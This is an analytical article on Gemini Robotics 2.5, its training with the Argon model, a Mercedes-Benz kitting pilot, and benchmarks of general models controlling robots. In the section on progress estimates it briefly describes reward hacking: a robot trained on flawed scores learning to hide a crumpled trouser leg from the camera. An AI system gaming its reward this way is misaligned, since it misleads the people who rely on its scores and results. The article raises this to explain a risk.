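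In a simulation, Argon can change one of these things at a time and see which change makes the lid close. It can also run far more trials than a laboratory could. Reliably detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 trials of each version. On a real robot, at a minute per trial, testing a single fix would take about 13 hours. It makes sense to discard weak ideas in simulation and try only the promising ones on hardware.

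A wrong diagnosis does fairly little harm under this arrangement, which matters because models in the FailBench tests often misjudged even whether a robot had succeeded. But the simulation must reproduce the failure. If the real lid sticks and the simulated one swings freely, every proposed fix will seem to work in simulation, even if it would fail on the robot.

### Labels and progress estimates

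Rao lists two more ways for Argon to help train robot models. Google hasn't said whether it used either of them for version 2.5.

Hindsight labeling means describing a recording after the fact. Suppose an operator meant to put a cup on the table but put it on a tray. Training the VLA on the recording with its original instruction would reinforce the wrong action, but with the label "put the cup on the tray," the recording becomes a correct example of another task. Labels can also add details the original instruction lacked, such as which fingers held the cup and when they let go.

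Argon would make this affordable for large collections. Earlier Gemini models used about 300 tokens for each second of video, most of them for the one image sampled each second. If Argon uses a similar number, an hour of video costs about $4.30 at its current input price, and 1,000 hours cost about $4,300. However, one image a second is too few to follow quick finger movements, and ten a second would cost closer to $40 an hour.

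Progress estimates can serve as a training signal. A robot that learns by trial and error needs to know which of its movements helped. If it receives only a success or failure at the end, it can't easily tell which of several hundred commands caused the result. A model that watches the video can estimate the progress at each moment, and the change from one moment to the next then becomes the score for the movement in between:

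score = progress afterward − progress before

For an attempt at folding trousers, the estimates might look like this:

| What the video shows | Estimated progress | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers lie flat | 0% | |
| One leg lies on top of the other | 35% | +35 |
| The top leg slips off | 20% | −15 |
| The leg is back in place | 40% | +20 |
| First fold complete | 70% | +30 |
| Second fold complete | 100% | +30 |

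The attempt succeeded, but the movement that let the leg slip received a negative score. Training can make that movement less likely and the others more likely. The scores add up to the final progress minus the starting progress, so a robot can't gain points by repeatedly undoing and redoing a fold.

Rao also mentions value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out from a given moment. A "dense" value function gives this estimate at every moment of the recording. Value can differ sharply from progress. For example, trousers that are 70% folded but sliding off the table have high progress and low value.

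These methods can also teach the robot mistakes. If the model gives a full score to trousers that only look folded from the camera's side, the robot will learn to hide the crumpled leg at the back. Such errors are a realistic concern because ER 2 scored modestly on progress classification. Argon can spend longer on each recording, which may improve its estimates.

### Results on more than 200 tasks

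Google tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks with real robots in a laboratory. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) mentions tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. 智东西 gives before-and-after success rates for seven tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
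| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Across the whole set, success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

智东西 describes the 30% to 100% as a relative gain, so a rate of 50% would rise to between 65% and 100%. The seven examples don't fit that range. The relative gain was 159% for the cup task and 1,900% for the pastry task, and a relative gain from zero is undefined. The range may consist of averages for groups of tasks, with unusually large gains among the published examples. Or Google may have meant percentage points, since all seven tasks gained between 40 and 95 points. A 30-point gain would raise a rate of 50% to 80%, compared with 65% for a 30% relative gain.

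The earlier model scored zero on five of the seven tasks, but it may not have been trained on them. If nobody had trained it to hang up a cardigan and version 2.5 had practiced this many times, the 62% would mostly show the value of practice on that task. A better test of the new model would give both versions the same training data.

The earlier model's score of zero on the dustpan task in the November comparison is also puzzling, because Google reported in July that Gemini Robotics 2 used a dustpan successfully 32% of the time with a five-fingered hand. The two tests must have differed in the robot, the details of the task or the model, so the rise from 32% to 52% doesn't measure progress between July and November.

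Google doesn't seem to have given the number of attempts for each task. If it made 20 attempts at serving pastry, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. That uncertainty is too small to explain a rise from 5% to 100%, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to let the robot work unsupervised.

The gains in speed and success rate multiply. Suppose the older model makes 60 attempts an hour and half of them succeed, so it completes 30 tasks. A model that works 20% faster and succeeds 65% of the time completes about 47, and one that works 30% faster and always succeeds completes 78. This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and leave nothing for a person to clean up.

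Version 2.5 is clearly much more dexterous than the model Google compared it with, but it failed to fold trousers three times out of five, more often than most people would. The results support Google's description of human-level dexterity for serving pastry and perhaps for closing a toolbox, but not yet for handling clothes.

### How much of the improvement came from Argon

Google doesn't seem to have published any comparison that isolates Argon's contribution. The November tests compare two finished models that probably differ in several ways, including the amount of real training data, so Argon's simulated runs could account for most of the improvement or very little of it.

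To find out, Google could train two copies of the model on the same real demonstrations and give only one Argon's practice runs. If that copy did better, Google could train a third on runs from simulations built by engineers, to test whether Argon's simulations were as good. Google made this kind of comparison for motion transfer in 2025.

Argon's main benefit may have been faster development rather than a higher success rate. EconoTimes reports that Google DeepMind credited Argon with helping to accelerate the model's development. If engineers could have built the same simulations in several months without Argon, it may have saved a lot of time without improving the final model. To show this, Google would need to publish a comparison of hours worked, which it hasn't done either.

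Using Argon in training also saves money and time later. Google pays for the calls to Argon once, as with programs that a model writes in advance, and every robot with that VLA can use the skill at full speed.

### Sorting parts for Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网, the trial took place on production lines that were in use. The companies call the trial a proof of concept, so the model was not yet a regular part of production.

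An Apollo 2 humanoid did kitting, which means collecting parts beforehand and arranging them in the order in which the cars arrive. Successive cars on a line may need different parts, and kitting saves workers the time of searching for each one. Apollo took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put each one in the right container for its place in the sequence. According to EconoTimes, Google's reason for automating this work is that technicians could spend more time on complex assembly.

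Gemini Robotics ER, the planner, tracked the whole job while version 2.5, the VLA, moved the arms and hands. If the next car needed a left-hand bracket, the planner would have to identify it as the next part and instruct the VLA to fetch it. The VLA would find a bracket it could grasp, lift it clear of the others and put it in the container. The planner would then check the result before moving on to the next part. Google doesn't seem to have said how the planner received the list of parts or which version of ER it used. ER 2 is the most likely, since Google had released it in July. No published account mentions Argon being used on the line.

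Loose brackets are hard to pick out of a bin. They hook into one another, so lifting one can drag out a second. Shiny metal reflects the factory lights, which makes edges hard to see. A left-hand bracket may look almost the same as a right-hand one from some angles. As the bin empties, the hand has to reach deeper between its walls.

Apollo succeeded 96% of the time. Humanoid.guide reported a failure rate about five times as high for Gemini Robotics 2 at sorting tools into kits with a gripper, but brackets of a few known types are probably easier to sort than a varied set of tools.

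Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive and co-founder, said that a few weeks of post-training had markedly improved the robot's performance, according to 智东西. Post-training here most likely means fine-tuning on data from the job itself. In July, Carolina Parada described Google's larger aim as "the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" (The Next Web, *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*). The pilot suggests that a factory would still need to adapt that layer to each new job, which might take weeks. That is much faster than developing a robot system from scratch, but a plant that changes its parts every month would need a new round of training almost as soon as it finished the last.

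Cardenas also said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. He didn't give figures, and a small drop in the success rate can mean a large increase in failures. For example, a robot whose success rate fell from 98% to 96% would fail twice as often. His company makes Apollo, so he has a commercial interest in presenting the move as a success.

### From one part to a full tray

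It is unclear what counted as one success. EconoTimes applies the 96% to "pick-and-pack operations," which suggests that each bracket counted separately, while 智东西 applies it to the task. The success rate for a whole tray depends heavily on which reading is correct.

If the robot has a 96% chance of placing each part correctly, independently of the others, it fills a ten-part tray without a mistake about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), so about one tray in three contains a mistake. If the 96% refers to complete ten-part trays instead, the robot places each part correctly about 99.6% of the time and makes roughly one mistake in 245 parts, rather than one in 25.

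A robot that notices its own mistakes can do much better. Suppose the planner detects a share d of the failures and the robot gets one more try after each of them. The chance of success per part becomes

0.96 + 0.04 × d × 0.96

ER 2's score of 82.4% on detecting success in videos includes successful attempts, so it is only a rough guide to d. The table uses the score for the middle column of results.

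| Parts in the tray | No second try | Second try after 82% of failures | Second try after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 | 44% | 85% | 97% |

These benefits apply only if the 96% is the success rate on first attempts. If Google also counted successes on a second try, the column without second tries is the right one, and there would be fewer failures left for better checking to fix.

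Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A bracket that falls back into the bin delays the work by a few seconds. If it lands on the floor, a person may have to pick it up. The most serious mistake is probably a wrong bracket that nobody notices, because it can reach the assembly worker or even end up in the car. A single percentage doesn't show how often each kind of mistake happened.

O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that a model's skill count rarely decides whether a factory will adopt it. Production managers need one station to run for thousands of cycles without a manual reset or an error the robot can't handle. O'Shei warns that a dropped bracket stops the station and holds up the whole line.

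By that standard, 96% per part is far too low unless the robot can recover by itself. The chance of 100 correct parts in a row would be under 2%. A 50% chance of 1,000 in a row would require a success rate of about 99.93%, or almost 60 times fewer failures. But O'Shei's standard concerns errors that the robot can't handle, and the published figure doesn't separate those from errors that Apollo corrected itself. Whether an error stops the line also depends on how the factory organizes the work. If the robot fills trays half an hour ahead of the line, it can drop a bracket and pick up another without delaying a car.

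Google hasn't published how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网 points out. The 96% figure is more reliable if it comes from more attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%, compared with 95% to 97% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

Speed may be just as important. Many car lines finish about one car a minute. If each car needs a ten-part tray, one robot has six seconds per part. At the earlier estimate of 0.8 seconds per ER 2 instruction, one call to choose a part and another to check it would use more than a quarter of that time, unless the planner worked while the arm was moving. If a robot took 12 seconds per part, the line would need a second one, however accurate the first was. It would also be useful to know how often people stepped in, since a robot that an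 employee has to watch all day saves the factory very little labor.

### Steering around obstacles and people

Version 2.5 also has a method for avoiding physical hazards. 智东西 describes it as guidance at inference time, meaning that it changes the robot's movements during the task without retraining the network. The method addresses accidents rather than the deliberate misuse covered by ASIMOV-Jailbreak.

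Google doesn't seem to have published the details. In a common form of this technique, the network first proposes a short series of movements, and a separate formula gives it a cost that rises as the arm comes closer to an obstacle. The system then shifts the movements in the direction that lowers the cost:

a′ = a − η∇C(a)

Here a is the proposed series of movements, C(a) is its cost, and ∇C(a) points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The number η sets the strength of the correction. If a coworker's coffee cup is in the way when Apollo reaches for a bracket, the correction bends the hand's path around the cup, and the hand still ends at the bracket.

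If the strength η is too small, the arm may still hit the cup, and if it is too large, the arm may stay too far from everything to do its job. Reaching into a bin is especially hard because the walls and the other brackets are all obstacles, yet the hand has to touch some of them. The formula would need to treat light contact with a bracket differently from contact with a person's arm.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a simpler approach in Google's earlier robot models, which can detect people entering the work area and are designed to stop. Stopping is safer in most situations, but a robot beside a busy walkway might stand still for much of the day, while one that can move around people could keep working.

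With the new method, the rate at which robots completed tasks safely rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. As with the 200 tasks, the accounts don't make clear whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and they don't include the starting rates. A relative gain of 43% would raise a starting rate of 60%, for example, to about 86%. A gain of 43 percentage points would only be possible from a starting rate of 57% or lower.

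A higher rate of safe completion doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions, because a robot can fall short by hitting someone or by stopping halfway without touching anyone. If the new method mainly reduced unnecessary stops, it made the robot more productive but not much safer. To judge the risk to people, a factory would need to know the number of contacts per hour and the force of each one.

The robot also needs enough distance to react. The first Gemini Robotics VLA needed a quarter of a second to respond to an image. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 meters a second covers 35 centimeters, and a robot hand moving toward the person at half a meter a second covers about 12 more. If version 2.5 reacts at the same speed, it has to start avoiding people when they are at least half a meter away, and somewhat earlier to allow time for the arm to slow down. A planner that receives one image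 a second would need far more distance, which is a good reason to put this kind of avoidance in the VLA.

Google DeepMind said the earlier stopping feature was not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Machines that work near people in factories generally need safety functions with a known, very low failure rate, which is difficult to certify for a neural network that interprets camera images. Google hasn't said whether people worked within Apollo's reach during the Mercedes-Benz pilot, or whether the new avoidance method was running at the time.

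## General models and robots outside Google

Google chose the tasks and robots for its own demonstrations. Other organizations have tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on robots and found a similar division of work. The models are good at planning and writing programs, but they usually depend on other software for balance and fast movement. Several robotics companies instead train a single system to do both kinds of work.

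### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which general models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A coding harness let each model write programs for the robot, run them and read the results.

For each task, a model got five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. The company then kept only the files the model had written, such as notes and code. Ten scored episodes followed, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Each scored episode started from a fresh copy of those files, so a model couldn't use what it had learned in earlier scored episodes.

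The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The clearest results were at the two extremes:

| Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal | Arrive without moving a package | Every model succeeded every time |
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
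| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully on a moving line's cart, with the hand open | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away | 5 dishes in the rack after 90 episodes, all models combined |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got a single piece in |

On the other four tasks combined, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 16 to 21 of 40 episodes, or about half. These tasks were playing a checkmate on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. The range comes from subtracting the 40 successes on its four perfect tasks, and at most five on the dishwasher task, from its total of 61.

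Piano keys and abacus beads stay attached to something, so the robot only has to press or push in the right place. A dish has to fit between the prongs of a rack, and the hand must let go without tipping it. Laundry changes shape in the hand, and the robot has to get all of it through the washing machine's opening. The conveyor task is a partial exception because it also requires a precise fit, but a rigid part and a cart of known shape are probably easier to handle with a program that the model has refined in practice.

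Failed episodes could earn partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra's 39 failures averaged about 26 points each, which raised its overall score to 71.0 out of 100. Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol third with 53.7, so none of the top three models came from Google.

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is probably real, but the two-episode difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol could easily be chance. The 100 episodes also provide weaker evidence than 100 independent trials would, because each model practiced each task in only one series, and a mistake in its notes could spoil all ten scored episodes of that task. Repeating the practice from the beginning would show how much of a score depends on luck in practice.

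### What keeps the humanoid upright

The perfect walking results suggest that the models sent commands such as a direction and a speed to a ready-made walking controller, which moved the humanoid's legs and kept it balanced. Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling" the humanoid, but they almost certainly didn't set every joint themselves, because a two-legged robot needs constant small corrections to stay upright.

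An earlier experiment on the same type of robot, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), supports this. General models controlled a simulated G1 without a ready-made controller. They could set the joints directly, write a control program, or train a small network by trial and error. None of them ever got the robot to stand up from a collapsed position. The researchers concluded that the general models of the time could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

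Berman and colleagues estimate that joint control in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. The models made 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. To remove speed as a factor, the team paused the simulator while each model chose its next joint command. The models still failed, so they would have needed better judgment about balance as well as faster replies. They did better with the four-legged Unitree Go2, which is much more stable, and several wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds.

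Researchers at Stanford University have built a set of commands that lets OpenAI's GPT-6 operate a G1 through several layers of software. According to 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, a stored map of the surroundings supports navigation, visual servoing handles grasping, and a whole-body controller carries out the movements. In visual servoing, software repeatedly compares the camera image with the desired view and moves the hand to reduce the difference. GPT-6 can therefore command the robot to grasp an object without correcting the hand's path itself, much as Argon did with its `grasp` command.

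### General models on robot arms

An arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so a slow model can control it more directly. In such tests, results depend heavily on the task.

量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF that uses physical two-armed robots and has 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Other models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

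GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher, at 79, on a different test with a physical arm, and Fable 5.2 scored 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. Robots' Last Exam tests jobs with many steps, such as working a cash register or making milk tea, where one bad grasp can ruin the drink. Both models scored zero for manipulation on that test, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

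RoboColiseum, a simulated contest, compared four general models using the same harness. Argon came last overall, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, but did very well at the long task of sorting parcels. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%.

The contest also included policies trained specifically for robots. The general models were better than these policies at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialized policy named Paimon beat all four general models at general manipulation, which included opening doors and pouring.

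Newer general models may have changed that order. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into one ranking, and by late November general models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Playground also found that the general models were still slow. In one set of RoboColiseum tests, trials averaged 32.5 minutes with the complete harness and 58 minutes without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target.

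How a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as which model is used. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed Trossen robot. When the model worked from camera images and chose the movements, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it picked ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, on an easier test. The camera-based method cost about $5 per attempt, far too much for most jobs that a robot repeats all day.

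### Project Fetch

Anthropic has run an experiment called Project Fetch twice with its general model, Claude, and a physical robot. In August 2025, it asked eight employees with little robotics experience to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. It divided them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025).

After practicing with the manufacturer's handheld controller, the teams had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They then had to write a program to steer the robot, track its position, detect the ball and make the robot fetch it autonomously. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch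 the ball autonomously.

Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. There were several methods online, some of them wrong, and the team without Claude rejected the easiest one because of bad information. The organizers eventually gave that team a hint.

In a follow-up experiment, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026, *Project Fetch*) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming alone in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The table compares the groups on the four tasks they all completed and on how much code each wrote over the whole experiment.

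| Who did the work | Time for four tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Four people with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Two teams are too few to measure precisely how much Claude helped people. A robotics engineer would also have been faster than either team. But the gap between three hours and ten minutes is so large that the newer model must have been much better at this work.

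Most of the work was ordinary programming, however. The robot dog already had software for walking, so none of the tasks required a model to work out how the legs should move. Claude failed only the task that depended on precise contact. Opus 4.7 got the robot into position behind the ball but didn't control the pushes well enough to bring it back. A light ball rolls away at a slightly different angle after each push, and the robot has to notice the error and correct its next move. The robot was capable of the task, because a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball.

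Opus 4.7 may have failed because it wrote a poor controller, not because its replies were slow, since a finished program can steer the robot without calling Claude again. Ilie and colleagues expect that a similar model could succeed with more time and more supporting software.

Berman and colleagues found other problems when models steered a physical Go2 using its camera. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can directly in front of the robot but classified it as safely to the left. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg and dragged it for a couple of meters. None of the models the team tried completed a single loop of the office hallways. The walking controller worked in these runs, but the models got the robot's position wrong, so a better planner would have helped more than a faster one.

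### Fast and slow parts in one system

Figure, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence develop VLAs that combine a large network for understanding the scene with a faster way of producing movement. Google's planner sends written instructions to its VLA. The other three companies put at least some of the slow reasoning inside the VLA, so training can adapt that reasoning to the robot's movements.

Figure's original Helix model, released in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, has two networks. A large one interprets the camera images and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a list of numbers to a much smaller network, which sends movement commands 200 times a second. Figure trained the two together, using errors in the robot's movements to adjust both. Helix 02, released in January 2026, added a third network that handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second.

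The latest version, Helix 2.5, came out in September 2026. Figure first trained it on Index, a large collection of recorded human behavior, and then made separate policies for tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. The company rented 30 homes that were new to the robot, and its founder, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video from them. According to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), training on Index raised the success rate from 8% to 56% with the same task data, network design and test. This is good evidence that the human recordings caused the improvement.

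*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) points out that "zero-shot" refers to the unfamiliar homes and objects, not the chores, since Figure had trained a separate policy for each of the three chores. Someone or something also has to choose which policy to run. A person could do that with a button, but a robot that has to decide for itself what a messy house needs would probably benefit from a planner.

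NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar design. Its vision-language part runs at 10 hertz, and a second part produces movements at 120 hertz. NVIDIA trained both parts together. In the next version, N1.5, it left the vision-language part unchanged while training the rest on robot data, so the two parts can work together even when only one is trained on robot data. Toropov classifies a newer version, N1.7, as an end-to-end model, meaning that one trained system turns images and instructions into movement.

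NVIDIA also has a separate network, *HOVER*, for the level below the VLA. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes it as turning a VLA's motion instructions into motor signals at high frequency. For example, the VLA could specify where the head and hands should go, and HOVER would move the rest of the body to match.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, uses one network to write the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then produce the movements for that step. A smaller section of the network specializes in movement and outputs 50 commands for each second. Toropov puts π0.5 in the same end-to-end category as GR00T N1.7.

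Physical Intelligence relies mainly on teleoperation, with hundreds of demonstrations of a task, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, without force sensors.

The table gives the rates the companies published for these 2025 designs, along with those of Google's first VLA. Later versions may run at different speeds.

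| System | Slower part | Faster part | How the parts are connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7 to 9 hertz | 200 hertz | Two networks trained together |
| GR00T N1 | 10 hertz | 120 hertz | Two parts trained together |
| π0.5 | Writes one step at a time | 50 hertz | One network |
| Gemini Robotics | About 4 hertz | 50 hertz | A network in a data center and a decoder on the robot |

All four systems separate slow work from fast work in some form, and none needs a separate general model to do it. Even the "slow" part of Helix is about 25 times as fast as Argon writing a short instruction. It has to be that fast because it helps guide movements as they happen, whereas Argon and ER 2 can plan between movements.

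### When a general model helps a VLA

Berman and colleagues tested whether a general model improves a VLA. They used a simulated arm for kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The VLA, MolmoAct, proposed each movement, and the general model could accept, change or replace it.

On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct performed better alone than with any of the general models. Claude Mythos Preview, otherwise one of the strongest models in the study, lowered the results more than two older Claude models did because it too often replaced movements that would have worked. The general models still did far better with MolmoAct than when they controlled the arm alone, where the best of them completed only 5.5% of the tasks.

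The team then added three tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself. The general models could help with these, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 were better than earlier Claude models at recognizing that MolmoAct was failing, but they often couldn't correct the failure.

This experiment probably overstates the harm a planner would do, because a general model that approves every movement has many chances to interfere. ER 2 gives its VLA one instruction for a whole step and does not intervene in individual movements. For a job like sorting brackets, which the VLA has practiced for weeks, a simple list of parts might work as well as a general model. A household robot would face unfamiliar tasks much more often, so the extra model could be worth its cost and delay.

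## Arguments over whether general models will replace robot models

Observers draw very different predictions from these results. General models such as Argon might take over the work of robot models, the current division of work might last, or general models might mainly help engineers develop robot models and seldom operate robots themselves. The predictions differ most on motor control, the rapid stream of commands that move a robot's joints and hands and keep it balanced.

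| Prediction | Planning | Motor control |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A general model replaces planners such as ER 2 | A general model eventually replaces the VLA too |
| Lasting division | A fast planner made for robots stays useful | Networks trained on robot data keep this job |
| Development | Either kind of model could plan | A VLA moves the robot, and a general model helps train it |

A general model could replace a robot model in two ways. It could do the robot model's job without any robot training, or Google could add robot data to the general model's training and stop offering a separate robot model. In the second case, someone would still have to collect the robot data.

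### What Google has said about its plans

Google's robotics leaders describe a general goal, but they are still building separate models to reach it. In July 2026 Parada told WIRED that Google was working toward "physical AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which she defined as getting a robot to do anything a human can. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had earlier told the magazine that he hoped to develop an operating system for many kinds of robots, much like Android for phones.

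Hassabis's comparison to Android is compatible with all three predictions. Android runs on phones from many manufacturers, but it consists of many programs, and each manufacturer adapts it to its own hardware. A robot operating system could likewise contain one model or several.

In January 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models on its new Atlas humanoid, starting with the car industry. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behavior for Atlas, said the company had wanted a partner to help it establish new kinds of VLAs. Ten months later, when Argon was already on sale, Parada presented version 2.5 as Google's most capable VLA. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics*, lists the family under "Specialized models," alongside video and music generators.

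Google therefore probably doesn't plan to drop VLAs soon, but there is little evidence here of what it expects in five years. Google doesn't seem to have announced whether a future general Gemini model will output movement commands, or whether the company will build another ER model on Gemini 4.

In October Rao wrote that developers could use Argon across "the entire robotics lifecycle," from controlling robots to research, but he did not say it would replace the VLA. In July, according to The Next Web, he had called true dexterity a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. On-Device 2, by comparison, may need almost 200 examples to adapt to a new robot. Rao made his July remarks before Google released Argon or version 2.5, so he may be more hopeful now.

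### Why general models might absorb robot models

The argument that general models will replace robot models starts with how quickly general models are improving. On XDOF's robot test, the success rate of OpenAI's best general model roughly doubled in two months. Among planning models, Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly matched ER 1.6 about three months after Google released it. Companies improve general models mainly for programmers, scientists and office workers, and robot developers benefit without paying for most of the research.

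General models can also do much of the job already. Argon planned the mug task, chose where to grasp, and could look again and retry after a failure. The argument also assumes that speed and price will keep improving, as they usually have from one model generation to the next. If so, robot training would give a model an advantage for only a few months at a time, and companies might stop paying for it.

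Few named people seem to argue that general models will replace robot models entirely. The Chinese outlet 量子位 came close with a headline about GPT-6.2 Astra dealing another heavy blow to robot models. The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA among the technology leaders who expect humanoids to perform surgery or work as butlers within a few years. But they expect this to come from training robots much as chatbots are trained, which is different from putting a chatbot in charge of a robot. NVIDIA also develops its own robot models.

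Supporters of absorption can also cite "The Bitter Lesson," a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods with a lot of computing power had overtaken systems built on human knowledge. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that this trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots. But a VLA also learns its movements from data, so Sutton's lesson favors a VLA over a hand-written harness at least as much as it favors Argon over a VLA.

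The argument that general models will absorb robot models is strong for planning. Argon and ER 2 take in the same kinds of data and output text, so a developer can swap one for the other fairly easily. The best objection is speed, which Hansen and Xu gave as a reason for building ER 2. But ER 2 gets at least part of its speed from its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a later Flash model might plan just as quickly without robot training.

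Motor control is much harder for a general model to take over because the model writes text. Two arms with seven joints each need 700 numbers a second if every joint receives 50 commands a second. Argon writes about 105 tokens a second, so even if each number took one token, it would be almost seven times too slow. It would also pause before each reply.

Google could solve this by adding a part that outputs movements directly, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.5. Training that part would require robot data, and the result would be a VLA. Supporters could reply that the general model would still have absorbed the robot model, just as general models have taken over image and speech recognition, which once needed separate models. That fairly describes what might happen to the products, but supporters who argue this give up the claim that general training alone is enough.

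A future ER model could provide evidence against general models replacing robot models in planning. If Google built one on Gemini 4, and it beat the underlying model at judging progress by as much as ER 2 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, then improvements in general models would not be reducing the value of robot training. In motor control, replacement would look doubtful if general models kept improving with ready-made grasps but did not improve without them.

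### Why the division might last

Text and pictures leave out much of what a hand feels. Rodney Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay, *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, that robots can't become dexterous without this information. Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

In one of his examples, from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In the mug demonstration, Argon's harness reported little more than whether the gripper was holding something.

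Simply collecting more data may not be enough, according to Brooks, because learning systems have succeeded partly through careful preparation of their input:

- **Speech:** software cuts the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and separates it into frequency bands, using methods that engineers developed for telephone networks.
- **Images:** the network keeps track of which pixels are neighbors and looks for the same patterns everywhere in the picture.
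- **Language:** the model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3).

Engineers could build on existing ways of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable technology for touch. Brooks mentions one early attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimeters away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements while its sensors record what it touches.

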